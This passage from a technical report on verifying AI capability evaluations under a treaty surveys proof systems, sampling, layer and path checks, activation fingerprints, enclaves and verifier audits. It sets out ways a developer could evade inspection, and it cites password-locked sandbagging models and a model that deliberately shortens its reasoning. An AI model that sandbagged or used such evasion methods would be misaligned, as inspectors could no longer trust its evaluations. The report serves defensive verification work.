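Risk-limiting audits of elections are a precedent for this approach. In several US states, officials compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, and states usually set it at 10 percent or less. Close races require more ballots, and if the sample leaves too much doubt, officials count all the ballots by hand. In Colorado, counties submit their ballot records before officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the random seed used to select ballots.

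The International Atomic Energy Agency uses similar reasoning for nuclear inspections. It starts from the amount of material needed for a bomb, works out how many containers a state would have to falsify to divert that much, and bases the sample size on that number. It has commonly planned for a detection probability of about 90 percent for the most sensitive material, and lower probabilities for other material.

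Neither precedent settles what rival states should accept for AI. Nuclear inspectors return regularly, so a state that keeps cheating is sampled again at each visit. A single AI evaluation might allow months of training that nobody can undo. *PrivaDE* (2025) suggests detection rates of 80 to 95 percent, but it is designed for data marketplaces, where a false result does much less damage. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* recommends sampling for repeated queries and for provers who face penalties if caught. At 95 percent detection, cheating has a positive expected value only if success is worth more than 19 times what the developer would lose by being caught. A state that expects only mild sanctions might still cheat.

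Reducing the risk takes little extra work, because the chance of escaping detection shrinks exponentially with the number of proofs. In the example with a declared score of 46 percent, 113 proofs reduce it to 1 percent. About 330 proofs reduce it to one in a million and take 51 minutes on one H100, so there is no good reason to accept a 5 percent chance when answers are short.

For agent tests, a higher chance of detection costs noticeably more. With 500 tasks of ten 200,000-token contexts each, a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 false results would take about 1,340 GPU-hours, or $3,700 to $4,700. Reducing the chance of missing all 20 to one in a million means proving 245 tasks, almost half the test, which would take about 4,750 GPU-hours and cost $13,000 to $17,000. Even the higher cost is small for a decision about whether to halt training.

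## Cutting the cost by checking only part of each computation

Sampling reduces the number of answers a developer has to prove, but every answer in the sample still needs a complete proof. A complete proof for an agent's 2-million-token context would take one H100 more than five days. Several schemes take less compute because they check only part of the computation behind an answer or replace the proof with a rerun. Each lacks something that a full proof provides: protection against every kind of cheating, secrecy of the weights, or independence from trusted hardware and people.

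### Proving a few random layers

*NanoZK* makes a separate proof for each layer and commits to the activations between layers, so an inspector can ask for some of these proofs and skip the rest. The weights stay hidden. But the inspector has to trust that the skipped layers were computed correctly, and full soundness requires checking every layer, according to the paper.

A developer can cheat by falsifying only one layer. It can run the model honestly up to that layer, alter the activations there so that the model gives a wrong answer, and run the remaining layers honestly. If the model has 60 layers and the inspector checks 6 at random, the chance of finding the false one is 10 percent. If the developer does this in n answers and the inspector draws new layers for each, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 percent for 5 false answers, 65 percent for 10 and 95 percent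 for 29. If the inspector instead drew 6 layers once and checked those for every answer, a developer that always falsified the same layer would have a 90 percent chance of never being caught, no matter how many answers it falsified.

If a careful cheater falsifies only one layer in each false answer, checking some layers of each sampled answer takes as many layer proofs as checking whole answers for the same chance of detection. In the earlier example, 200 of 5,000 answers are false. Proving 74 whole answers takes 4,440 layer proofs and gives a 95 percent chance of detection. Proving 6 layers in each of 740 answers takes the same number of proofs and also gives a 95 percent chance. Checking some layers does better only if the developer ran a different model, because then almost any layer would expose it.

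*NanoZK* proposes choosing which layers to check by Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to a layer's weights affect the model's output. In GPT-2, the half of the layers with the highest scores accounts for 64.7 percent of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3 percent for a random half. Across three models, the average gain over random selection is 9.6 percentage points.

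Checking only the most sensitive half of the layers is useful against accidental errors, which do the most harm in those layers. But a developer that knows the rule can calculate the same sensitivity scores and falsify a layer outside the chosen half. The chance of detection is then zero, compared with 50 percent if the half were chosen at random. Giving sensitive layers higher odds in a random draw has a milder form of this weakness, since the developer will falsify the layer with the lowest odds. The inspector's best option is therefore to give every layer equal odds. An inspector without the weights also could not calculate the scores, and would have to accept the developer's ranking.

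As with a sample of whole answers, the inspector must draw the layers after the developer has committed, since a developer that knew them in advance would falsify a different layer. *NanoZK* suggests deriving the choice from a hash of the commitments. That would be a mistake when only a tenth of the layers are checked. If the hash selected the false layer, the developer could change a commitment and hash again, and each attempt would have a nine in ten chance of missing that layer. Drawing the layers from a public beacon after the developer has committed avoids this.

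### Opening random paths through the trace

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, does without proofs of the arithmetic. The inspector recomputes a tiny part of the model directly:

1. The developer commits to the weights in advance and to the trace of each answer.
2. The inspector picks one output value at random. The developer reveals it, together with all the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
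3. The inspector recomputes the value and checks that it matches.
4. The inspector picks one of the revealed activations at random and repeats the check one layer earlier, continuing until it reaches the prompt.

The researchers first considered checking single neurons at random. This worked poorly because the differences between two models showed up mainly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path, by contrast, always includes late layers and connects the output to the actual prompt.

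For Llama-2-7B on a consumer graphics card, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. The commitment was 67,000 times faster, but it covered only 64 token positions. If zkLLM's proof covered 2,048, as in Sun and colleagues' own tests, the commitment was closer to 2,000 times faster per token. Checking was also faster, at 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

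The method relies on trace separation, the assumption that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, and that these differences are widespread enough for a random path to encounter one. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5 percent. Across 25 texts, the activations differed in every block of the model, slightly in the first and about 20 times as much in the last. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting activations to fit a chosen output, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

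The inspector has to tolerate some rounding error, but a looser tolerance makes forgery easier. In one attack on a three-layer test network, no forged trace passed at a tolerance of 0.001, but about 12 percent passed at 0.01 and 73 percent at 0.1.

Most of these experiments involve a developer that runs a different model. A developer that wants to fail a multiple-choice question can instead run the right model and raise the score of one wrong letter. The inspector could catch this by always starting from the scores of the possible letters, but then the developer could alter a neuron further back. If one of a layer's N neurons is false, a random path finds it with a probability of 1/N, or 0.02 percent at Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096. A 95 percent chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths, or 42 gigabytes of openings for one answer, which is three times the size of the model. Anchuri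 and colleagues regard protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

Each opened path also reveals, by a rough count, about 800,000 of the model's 7 billion weights. Opening one path for each of 5,000 answers would therefore expose roughly half of the model.

Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the checks along the path in zero knowledge instead of revealing the numbers. They have not built this, but it should be fast. A path involves about 6 megabytes of weights and activations, so at the speed Solberg measured for the hash function BLAKE3, proving the hashes would take about 0.3 seconds, plus the time for commitments. This would keep the weights secret, but a small edit to the trace would be as hard to find as when the numbers are revealed.

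### Activation fingerprints

A checker that has the weights can rerun the model, but runs on different chips give slightly different numbers even when the developer is honest. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. For every 32 tokens, the developer takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes. Storing all the activations would take about 1,000 times as much space. Large activations work best because rounding affects them least.

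The checker runs the model over the finished transcript in a single pass and compares the activations with the fingerprint. For LLaMA-2-13B, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model on computers contributed by strangers and used TOPLOC to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and the project could save more computation by checking random batches and penalising contributors who failed.

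In Ong and colleagues' tests, the fingerprints separated honest from dishonest runs without error. They counted how many of the 128 values had a different exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its size) and rejected a run with more than 38 mismatches:

| Test | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs or attention software | at most 28 |
| Same model, with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | at least 67 |
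| Different model | more than 120 |

For evaluations, the fingerprint's main weakness is that it shows which model processed a text but not which model wrote it. A developer could have a weak model write the answers, or write wrong answers by hand, and then run the real model over them to get genuine fingerprints. The checker would need to confirm separately that the real model would have chosen each token. *INTELLECT-2* includes a check on sampling.

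Ong and colleagues also warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are much harder to detect. This is a problem for capability tests, because a little fine-tuning might be enough to make a model fail questions about pathogens.

The TOPLOC paper's comparison with zkLLM is wrong. It lists 986 seconds for making a proof and 803 seconds for checking it, and concludes that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. In fact, zkLLM takes 986 seconds for a one-time commitment and 803 seconds for proving, and one proof can cover the whole transcript. TOPLOC still takes far less computation, but only a checker that is allowed to hold the weights can use it.

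### Hidden test tokens in private inference

Private inference hides the questions from the developer, which a zero-knowledge proof does not do. In one version, secure multi-party computation, two or more computers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and together they run the model on a prompt that none of them can read. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) also use this secrecy to check the computation.

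The inspector inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. The model processes them separately, so they don't affect its answer. The inspector knows the correct outputs for the sentinels from a table prepared by a trusted party. The computers cannot detect which positions hold sentinels, so if they run a different model, those outputs will be wrong. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which changed the outputs by at least 471 on the researchers' scale, while rounding differences between honest runs changed them by at most 10.9.

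Checking three positions leaves the others unprotected. A cheater could corrupt only the last position, which normally produces the answer. With three sentinels in a 128-token prompt, a sentinel would be in that position only 2 percent of the time.

A second version of the protocol closes this gap by mixing one of 100 secret noise patterns into the prompt. A small predictor then has to recover the right pattern from the model's output at every position. A cheater who skips a position has at most a 1 percent chance of guessing the pattern. But the predictor is right only about 99 percent of the time, so if its errors at different positions were independent, an honest run on a 128-token prompt would pass only 28 percent of the time. The inspector could tolerate a few mismatches, but that would let a cheater spoil a few positions.

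Private inference with this protocol took 22.1 seconds for one output token from Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. For 100 tokens, Pal and colleagues report 2,260 seconds compared with 35,860, but their zkLLM figure includes a new proof for every token. A single zkLLM proof over the finished 228-token transcript should take little more time than the proof for one token, because most of zkLLM's time for short texts is fixed. zkLLM would then be several times faster than this protocol for a 100-token answer.

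The protocol also assumes that the weights are public and that the computers' operators do not all collude. A developer and a rival state could each run one of the computers, since they would be unlikely to collude. The developer would then need a version of the protocol that also hides the weights from its rival, and someone would have to prove that the table of sentinel outputs is correct. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a single computer work on encrypted data, needs no second operator but is much slower. Pal and colleagues cite a system that takes about 10 minutes to process a 128-token text on a model with only 110 million parameters.

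### Settling disputes by finding the first wrong step

Some systems accept a result unless somebody objects. The developer publishes the answer with a commitment to the trace, and others have a fixed period to rerun the computation. If a challenger gets a different answer, the two sides compare their values at the halfway point. If those agree, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed section until a single step is left, which a referee recomputes.

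Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for neural networks in which the last step checks a single neuron. It takes 30 rounds for a trace of a billion values, and the correct answer is accepted as long as one of the two sides is honest.

Rounding differences are a problem here too. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that two honest training runs diverge, so a dispute procedure that requires exact agreement always fails. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead allows each operation a margin of error based on measurements from four types of GPU. On Qwen3-8B, this adds 0.3 percent to the running time when nobody disputes the result. A dispute takes about 11 rounds if the two sides halve the computation each round, or about 3 if they divide it into 12 or more parts.

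For the last step, the referee can use a theoretical limit on rounding error, but this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the margins measured for language models. Up to 2.4 percent of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the theoretical limit. None succeeded against the measured margins, but enforcing those requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority. A model that computed only in whole numbers would need no allowance for rounding error, because every honest run would give identical values.

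The greater obstacle for secret models is finding a challenger. Yao and colleagues designed their system for public weights, and the challenger needs computing power comparable to the developer's. If nobody outside the company can rerun the model, nobody can object, and a false result becomes final. Even honest results don't become final until the challenge period ends, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out.

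Yao and colleagues rely on fines to discourage cheating. If checks catch 5 percent of false results, the fine has to be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. Such a fine could deter a company that wants to save money by using a cheaper model, but it is less likely to deter a state that could gain months of training from a false score.

### Rerunning the test in a hardware enclave

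An enclave can keep the weights secret without a mathematical proof. The developer loads the encrypted weights into a sealed part of a chip, which runs the test and signs a record of it with a key that the manufacturer installed. An inspector needs only the manufacturer's public key to check the signature. *Trust, but verify* (2025) notes that even if an enclave is running a certain model, the server may answer requests with a different model. The signed record must therefore include the weight commitment, the prompts and the answers.

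Intel's SGX, an early enclave, had about 90 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a language model. *Toward Web 4.0* describes how Tramèr and Boneh had an ordinary GPU do the heavy computation while the enclave checked the results. For two image classifiers, this was 6 to 20 times faster than doing everything in the enclave. A later design reduced the overhead for VGG-16 from 26 times the normal running time to 1.09 times. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own protected mode.

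*Trust, but verify* puts the slowdown from using an enclave on ordinary processors at up to a factor of two. If the same held for GPUs, rerunning 5,000 multiple-choice questions on Llama 4 Maverick would take about 22 minutes of GPU time, compared with 12.9 hours for full proofs. An enclave can also run the original floating-point model and handle any transcript length the model accepts.

In return, the inspector has to trust the hardware. *VeriLLM* notes that the hardware is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from signs such as the timing of memory access. The developer also has the chip in its own building and can attack the chip directly. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could sign a record of a test that never took place.

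For a treaty, the chip manufacturer's nationality matters. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that neither Nvidia nor the US government could forge a signature, and an American inspector would need the same trust in Chinese chips. The developer could run a model that uses whole-number arithmetic on one chip from each side and show that the answers match. A false result would then pass only if both chips were compromised, but a flaw in either one could leak the weights.

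### Which combinations make sense

The table compares the schemes with a full proof. Costs come from different models and machines, so they indicate only rough scale.

| Scheme | Cost | What the checker must hold | What it reveals | Cheating that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof with FlashProve | 70 to 95 times a normal run | weight commitment | architecture | altered replies within the tolerance of the looser check |
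| Proofs of 6 in 60 layers | about a tenth of proving all layers | weight commitment | architecture | one false layer, 90% of the time |
| Random paths | 5.8 ms to commit, for Llama-2-7B | weight commitment | some weights and activations with each path | small edits to the output or the trace |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms per token, plus a rerun by the checker | weights | nothing more to a checker with the weights | text from another source, slight fine-tuning |
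| Sentinels with noise | 22 s for one token, for Llama-2-7B | table of correct sentinel outputs | weights, which are public | collusion between the computers' operators |
| Disputes with TAO | 0.3% extra, plus a rerun by a challenger | weights and similar hardware | weights and intermediate values | anything that nobody challenges |
| Enclave | up to twice a normal run on ordinary processors | manufacturer's public key | nothing, if the chip is secure | forged signatures, attacks on the chip |

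For short answers, full proofs are already so cheap that a developer has no reason to settle for less.

Checking random paths could complement full proofs by verifying that customers get the same model the developer tested. Path checks are good at detecting when a developer has swapped the whole model, as it would by testing a weak model and selling a strong one. Once someone builds a zero-knowledge version of the path check, a developer could make full proofs for the test and add the path check to some customer requests.

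Enclaves are the most practical stopgap for reasoning and agent transcripts that are too long for current provers. The developer should run a model that uses whole-number arithmetic in the enclave, commit cryptographically to every transcript, and keep the weights and transcripts. Once a prover can handle transcripts of this length, the inspector can pick a random sample and demand full proofs of the original answers. A developer that forged the enclave's signatures would then risk being caught, although perhaps only after months of further training. Fully proving only the short transcripts would not deter forgery, because the developer could forge signatures for just the long ones.

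## Checking a submitted proof and finding its gaps

An inspector who receives a set of proofs needs several things that did not come with them: the registered weight commitment, the fingerprint of the agreed program, the prompts or their hash, the random number for the seed, and a verifier built from published source code. If the verifier took these from the developer's files, it would only confirm that the files agree with each other. The inspector should also test the verifier before the first real submission by changing one byte of a valid sample proof and checking that the verifier rejects it.

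### The five checks

The inspector first compares the weight commitment in each proof with the registered one. If one proof in 5,000 has a different commitment, a different model probably answered that question. If all the proofs share the same wrong commitment, the developer may have changed the model after registering it, or may only have replaced a commitment that reached its usage limit. A FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, according to Solberg, and its replacement won't match it even if the weights are the same, because the replacement includes new randomness.

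Even when the commitment matches, the weights can fall outside the range that Solberg's soundness theorem assumes, which is −127 to 127. Weights outside this range can make a sum wrap around the prime, and a false result could then pass. Anyone can check the range if the weights are public, but a developer with secret weights would have to prove it. Solberg has not built this proof but estimates that it would take about 33 billion lookups once per model, less than 5 percent of the number in a single 16,384-token proof.

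The inspector next checks the prompts by converting each question and the agreed template to tokens and comparing them, or their hash, with the input in the proof. If a 300-token prompt has become 312 tokens, the developer has added something, and if it has become 250, part of the question is missing. If the model samples its answers, the inspector also recalculates the seed from its own random number.

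The third check is to run the verifier, which accepts or rejects each proof. A falsified answer can cause a rejection, but so can a damaged download or mismatched software versions, so the inspector should download the file again and try a second verifier. If the two verifiers disagree, at least one has a bug, and the inspector should keep the file and suspend judgement until someone finds the bug. Solberg's verifier compares the claim and the commitments before it does any heavy computation, so a proof for the wrong weights fails quickly, but a proof that is false only in its last part takes as long to reject as a valid one does to accept.

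The inspector also has to specify which claim the verifier should check. For example, a default FlashProve proof covers only one token of a 500-token reply. In systems that prove each layer separately, the inspector must confirm that the layer proofs come from the same run. Otherwise, a developer could combine valid proofs of layers from different prompts. *NanoZK* links the layers with a chain of hashes, which takes about 12 microseconds to check for a 12-layer model.

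The inspector then recalculates the score. If the developer declares 46 percent on 5,000 questions (2,300 correct answers) but the inspector counts 2,325, the developer's marking script may have rejected 25 correct answers because of their format. The agreed scoring rule determines whether those answers count. The inspector should also check that each answer ends with a stop token or at the maximum length, because FlashProve does not check this. If the answers are secret, the proof of the score must refer to the same committed transcripts as the proofs of the answers. Otherwise, the developer could prove a correct score for a different set of answers.

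Finally, the inspector checks that no transcripts or proofs are missing. A test with 5,000 questions and ten attempts at each should have 50,000 transcripts. If the developer has committed to only 49,988, the 12 missing ones might be the model's only successes. Each combination of question and attempt number must appear exactly once, and every transcript in the random sample needs a proof. The counting takes seconds, so the inspector can do it as soon as the files arrive.

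### What FlashProve's machine-checked proofs cover

Passing all five checks means little if the verifier accepts false proofs. Anthropic's team tried to rule this out with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. They defined completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean and proved that FlashProve's protocol has all three properties.

The release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so inspectors would normally use the other, a C++ program that no theorem covers. According to Pogorelec, the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

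That agreement is good evidence that the C++ verifier handles ordinary proofs correctly. But a cheater would look for an unusual file that only the C++ verifier accepts, and the test proofs may not include one like it. The inspector can reduce this risk by also running the Lean verifier on the submitted proofs, or at least on those that decide the result. A sample of 74 answers would require 74 slow checks. Each government could also write its own verifier from the published specification.

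Anthropic warns of a second gap, since it does not promise that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code all match. Someone has to compare the three by hand, and the release includes an interactive tool to help.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. It gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

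A true statement that is weaker than people think is more dangerous than a false one like this, which does little harm because nobody can prove it. The same post reports that OpenAI published Lean code for about 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A soundness theorem for FlashProve could also be weaker than expected, for example if its definition of a correct answer left out one of the rules the parties had agreed on.

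An inspector should also compile the Lean code instead of relying on someone else's report that it compiles. This can take a large computer: the blogger ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to finish. The inspector should search the code for unproved assumptions and for "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. Lean's checker has also had a soundness bug, so it makes sense to repeat the check whenever a corrected version of the checker comes out.

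Still, writing a protocol in Lean can reveal errors that human readers miss. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an error found this way in 30 pages of mathematics about the company's proof protocols. The company had claimed that one protocol leaked nothing, but the Lean work showed that it could leak a negligible amount, and the guarantee held only against a verifier that followed the rules. Claude wrote the Lean proofs with little supervision, but people still had to compare each formal statement with the English one.

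FlashProve's prover has not been formally verified. This is a risk for the developer, because a bug in the prover could leak information about the weights through the proofs or make honest proofs fail. It does not make the inspector more likely to accept a false proof, because soundness has to hold against any prover, including one written by a cheater.

Recent work suggests that Anthropic could also close the gap between the Lean protocol and the C++ verifier. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal directly for the machine code of its protocol library. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. FlashProve's verifier would need its own definitions, and inspectors from both sides would have to read them.

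### What a soundness error leaves out

FlashProve's soundness error is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but a cheater's overall chance of success is higher because it can try many times. Solberg shows that each hash calculation has at most a 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ chance of success. A cheater that ran at roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network, 10²¹ hashes per second, for a month would have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of forging a proof. The bound is adequate because a developer could not use nearly that much computing power unnoticed.

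Solberg also lists the error of each step so that others can check the total. One step combines several techniques in a way that no published theorem covers exactly. Solberg points this out and argues that the step is safe because its estimated error is only about 2⁻¹⁶⁴.

A proof can also have a very small soundness error and still establish only a weak claim. *FlashProve-Next* limits the chance of a false proof to 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is about as strict as Solberg's bound. But at its default settings, the claim allows almost half of the computation to be wrong and almost half of the generated tokens to break the sampling rule. That may be strict enough to catch a company that secretly sells a cheaper model, but in a capability test, a developer could use the same tolerance to replace the final line of every answer. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth increases the number of samples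 in each proof from 315 to 2,073 and still lets the developer change a single letter.

| System | Published soundness bound | Machine-checked parts | Main open point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | the protocol and the slower verifier | whether the paper, the Lean protocol and the code match |
| Sable | 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ per hash calculation | none | one step without an exact theorem; range of secret weights |
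| *FlashProve-Next* | 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ attempts | parts of the protocol and the verifiers | wrong computation and tokens that the claim tolerates |
| Attestable | none | none published | the whole proof system |

Attestable claims 100 bits of security, which would correspond to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but noze found no published analysis or parameters that outsiders could use to confirm this.

### A weakness in non-interactive proofs

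Soundness theorems for non-interactive proofs usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are completely random, whereas real hash functions are fixed programs. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and fail with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same failure in a standard protocol that real systems use. The protocol is based on GKR, which applies sum-check to a program layer by layer. For any program, they could build another that gives the same outputs in normal use and in testing but lets a cheater produce a valid proof of a false output.

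Proposed repairs make the challenges too hard for the program being proved to compute, or restrict which programs the proof system accepts. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev also proposed a change to how the challenges are derived, intended to block such attacks.

The attack requires a specially built program, so the inspector should insist on one that both sides have written or reviewed. A transformer with an agreed architecture leaves a cheater little room to design such a program. Solberg's system uses GKR only to add up the fractions in its lookup argument, which is a simple, fixed calculation. The risk is greater in agent tests, where a developer might supply its own code to run in a zkVM. The weights could also pose a risk, because the developer chooses them and a large network can encode many kinds of calculation. An inspector should therefore ask whether a prover includes one of the repairs,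 even if no one has shown an attack on that prover.

### How long the evidence stays good

A government may want to use a proof years later, for example to show that a rival's model was below the threshold when training resumed. By then, someone with a large quantum computer might be able to forge proofs that rest on elliptic curves, such as those from zkLLM and *NanoZK*, which uses the Halo2-IPA proof system. Nobody knows of a comparable attack on the hash functions in FlashProve and Sable.

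Quantum computers would still help an attacker somewhat. A quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of attempts a classical search needs, so forging a proof with a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take around 2⁵⁰ quantum hash calculations. At a million calculations per second, one machine would need roughly 30 years, and a hundred machines would need about three. A treaty meant to last for decades could require a smaller soundness error, but this would make the proofs larger.

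An elliptic-curve proof is still good evidence after the first such quantum computer appears if a government can show that it received the proof earlier, when nobody could have forged it. Without a record of its age, the proof would be worthless. Each government should therefore publish a hash of every submission on the day it arrives. The date should not depend only on an elliptic-curve signature, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge that too.

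A proof can keep the weights secret for longer than it remains sound. With the usual elliptic-curve commitment, every possible set of weights fits the published value equally well, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the real ones. However, a developer with a quantum computer could open an old commitment to different weights. Hash-based commitments would still bind the developer to the original weights, but their secrecy depends on the hash function remaining secure.

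To recheck a proof later, an inspector also needs the verifier's source code, the tokeniser, the agreed program and the scoring rule, all in the versions in force at the time. These take up little space compared with the proofs, which are useless without them.

### What a valid proof does not show

A developer can pass every check with a model that is not its strongest. The developer could commit to last year's model, submit valid proofs for it, and keep a better model for internal use.

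A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring developers to register a commitment for every model, including intermediate versions saved during training. Committing to 1,000 versions of a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick would take 650 hours of processor time at FlashProve's speed of about 39 minutes each, and would cost about $1,800 to $2,300 at October's rental prices. The inspector could then choose which version to test. If customers could also request proofs, a developer selling an unregistered model would risk a customer noticing that its commitment was not registered.

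But a registry contains only the models that a developer declares. An unregistered model that stays inside the company never has to answer an outside request, so finding it takes other evidence, such as data centre inspections. A commitment reveals nothing about a model's abilities, so an inspector who sees 1,000 commitments can only guess from their dates which model is strongest. Models can also improve after registration. A few hours of fine-tuning can produce a new version, and better tools or more reasoning time can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

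The developer may also have trained the model to underperform. Teo van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can make a language model hide knowledge of a chosen subject unless the prompt contains a password. When such a model gives wrong answers, its arithmetic is still correct, so every proof is valid. Committing to the weights before the questions arrive doesn't prevent this, because the developer can train the model this way knowing only the subject of the test.

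An inspector could ask the developer to fine-tune the committed model on correct answers to some of the questions and then test it on the rest. A large jump in the score would suggest that the model had previously scored below its ability. The developer would have to prove that it fine-tuned the model properly, which VeriLoRA and similar provers are designed to show for models of up to 13 billion parameters. A small jump would be inconclusive, since the training may have failed to bring out the hidden ability. The model may also underperform without the developer intending it. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes one such case, in which a model deliberately shortens its own reasoning.

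Finally, a proof about an integer model does not show how the floating-point model that customers use would behave. *FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid this problem. It records values from the ordinary floating-point run and proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within a small margin for rounding. In tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert computations. Its complete proofs are limited to small models, and one for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds. Nobody has yet proved that this faster version of the system keeps the weights secret.
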